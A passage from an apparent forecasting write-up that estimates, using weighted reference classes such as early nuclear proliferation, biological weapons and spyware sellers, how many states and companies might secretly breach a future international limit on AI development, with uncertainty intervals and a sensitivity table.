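| Biological, before 1986 | 3.5% | 7% | 1 | 7% | 15% |
| Spyware | 33% | 37% | 0.25 | 13% | 10% |
| Stem-cell sellers | 7% | 7% | 0.5 | 4% | 10% |
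| Technologies nobody pursued | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% | 10% |

The early nuclear period gets the most weight because a new AI agreement would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its first years, before members had seen what happened to violators. The later period gets less weight because it began only after about seventeen years.

The weighted average is about 15%, or three attempts among 20 actors. Counting all this evidence as ten observations gives a standard deviation of 2.6 and an 80% interval from zero to seven attempts, with a 17% chance of no attempts. Counting it as 48 observations would cut the chance of no attempts to 7%, which is more confidence than the evidence supports.

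That interval assumes exactly 20 capable actors. Assuming instead a 25% chance of nine actors, a 50% chance of 20 and a 25% chance of 50 raises the average to 3.7 attempts and widens the 80% interval to between zero and nine. The median is lower than the average, at two, because a few outcomes with many attempts pull the average up.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values, which give three attempts.

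| Input | Range tried | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of capable AI actors | 9 to 50 | 1.4 to 7.5 |
| Class that gets all the weight | Technologies nobody pursued, or nuclear 1968–1984 | 0.2 to 5.9 |
| Multiplier on the nuclear odds | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Chance that a real attempt is known | All attempts known, or 0.5 for nuclear and 0.3 for biological | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| States able to start a nuclear programme | 69 to 34 | 2.2 to 4.0 |

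Varying the number of capable actors produces the widest absolute range of forecasts, slightly wider than varying the reference class. Proportionally, the choice of class matters far more, since it changes the forecast about thirtyfold, compared with less than sixfold for the number of actors. The top of the actor range is also doubtful, because newcomers are probably less keen to pursue these capabilities.

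More research on hidden weapons programmes would therefore improve this forecast less than a better list of capable AI actors. Counting cases will not settle how much weight each reference class should get, but much of the disagreement about the weights is about how firmly governments would enforce the limit. If they enforced it from the start as firmly as they enforced the nuclear rules after 1984, the later nuclear share would apply and the forecast would be 0.3 attempts. If they enforced it only as well as in the 1970s, the forecast would be about six.

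A weakness of the forecast is that 14 of the 20 actors are companies, while four of the six classes, with 80% of the weight, describe governments. The denominator of the only class made up of businesses is a guess. If governments tried at a rate of 15% and companies at half that rate, the expected number would fall from three to about two. Companies might equally try at twice the government rate, because a company that trains ever larger commercial models is already close to the limit, and the expected number would then be about five.
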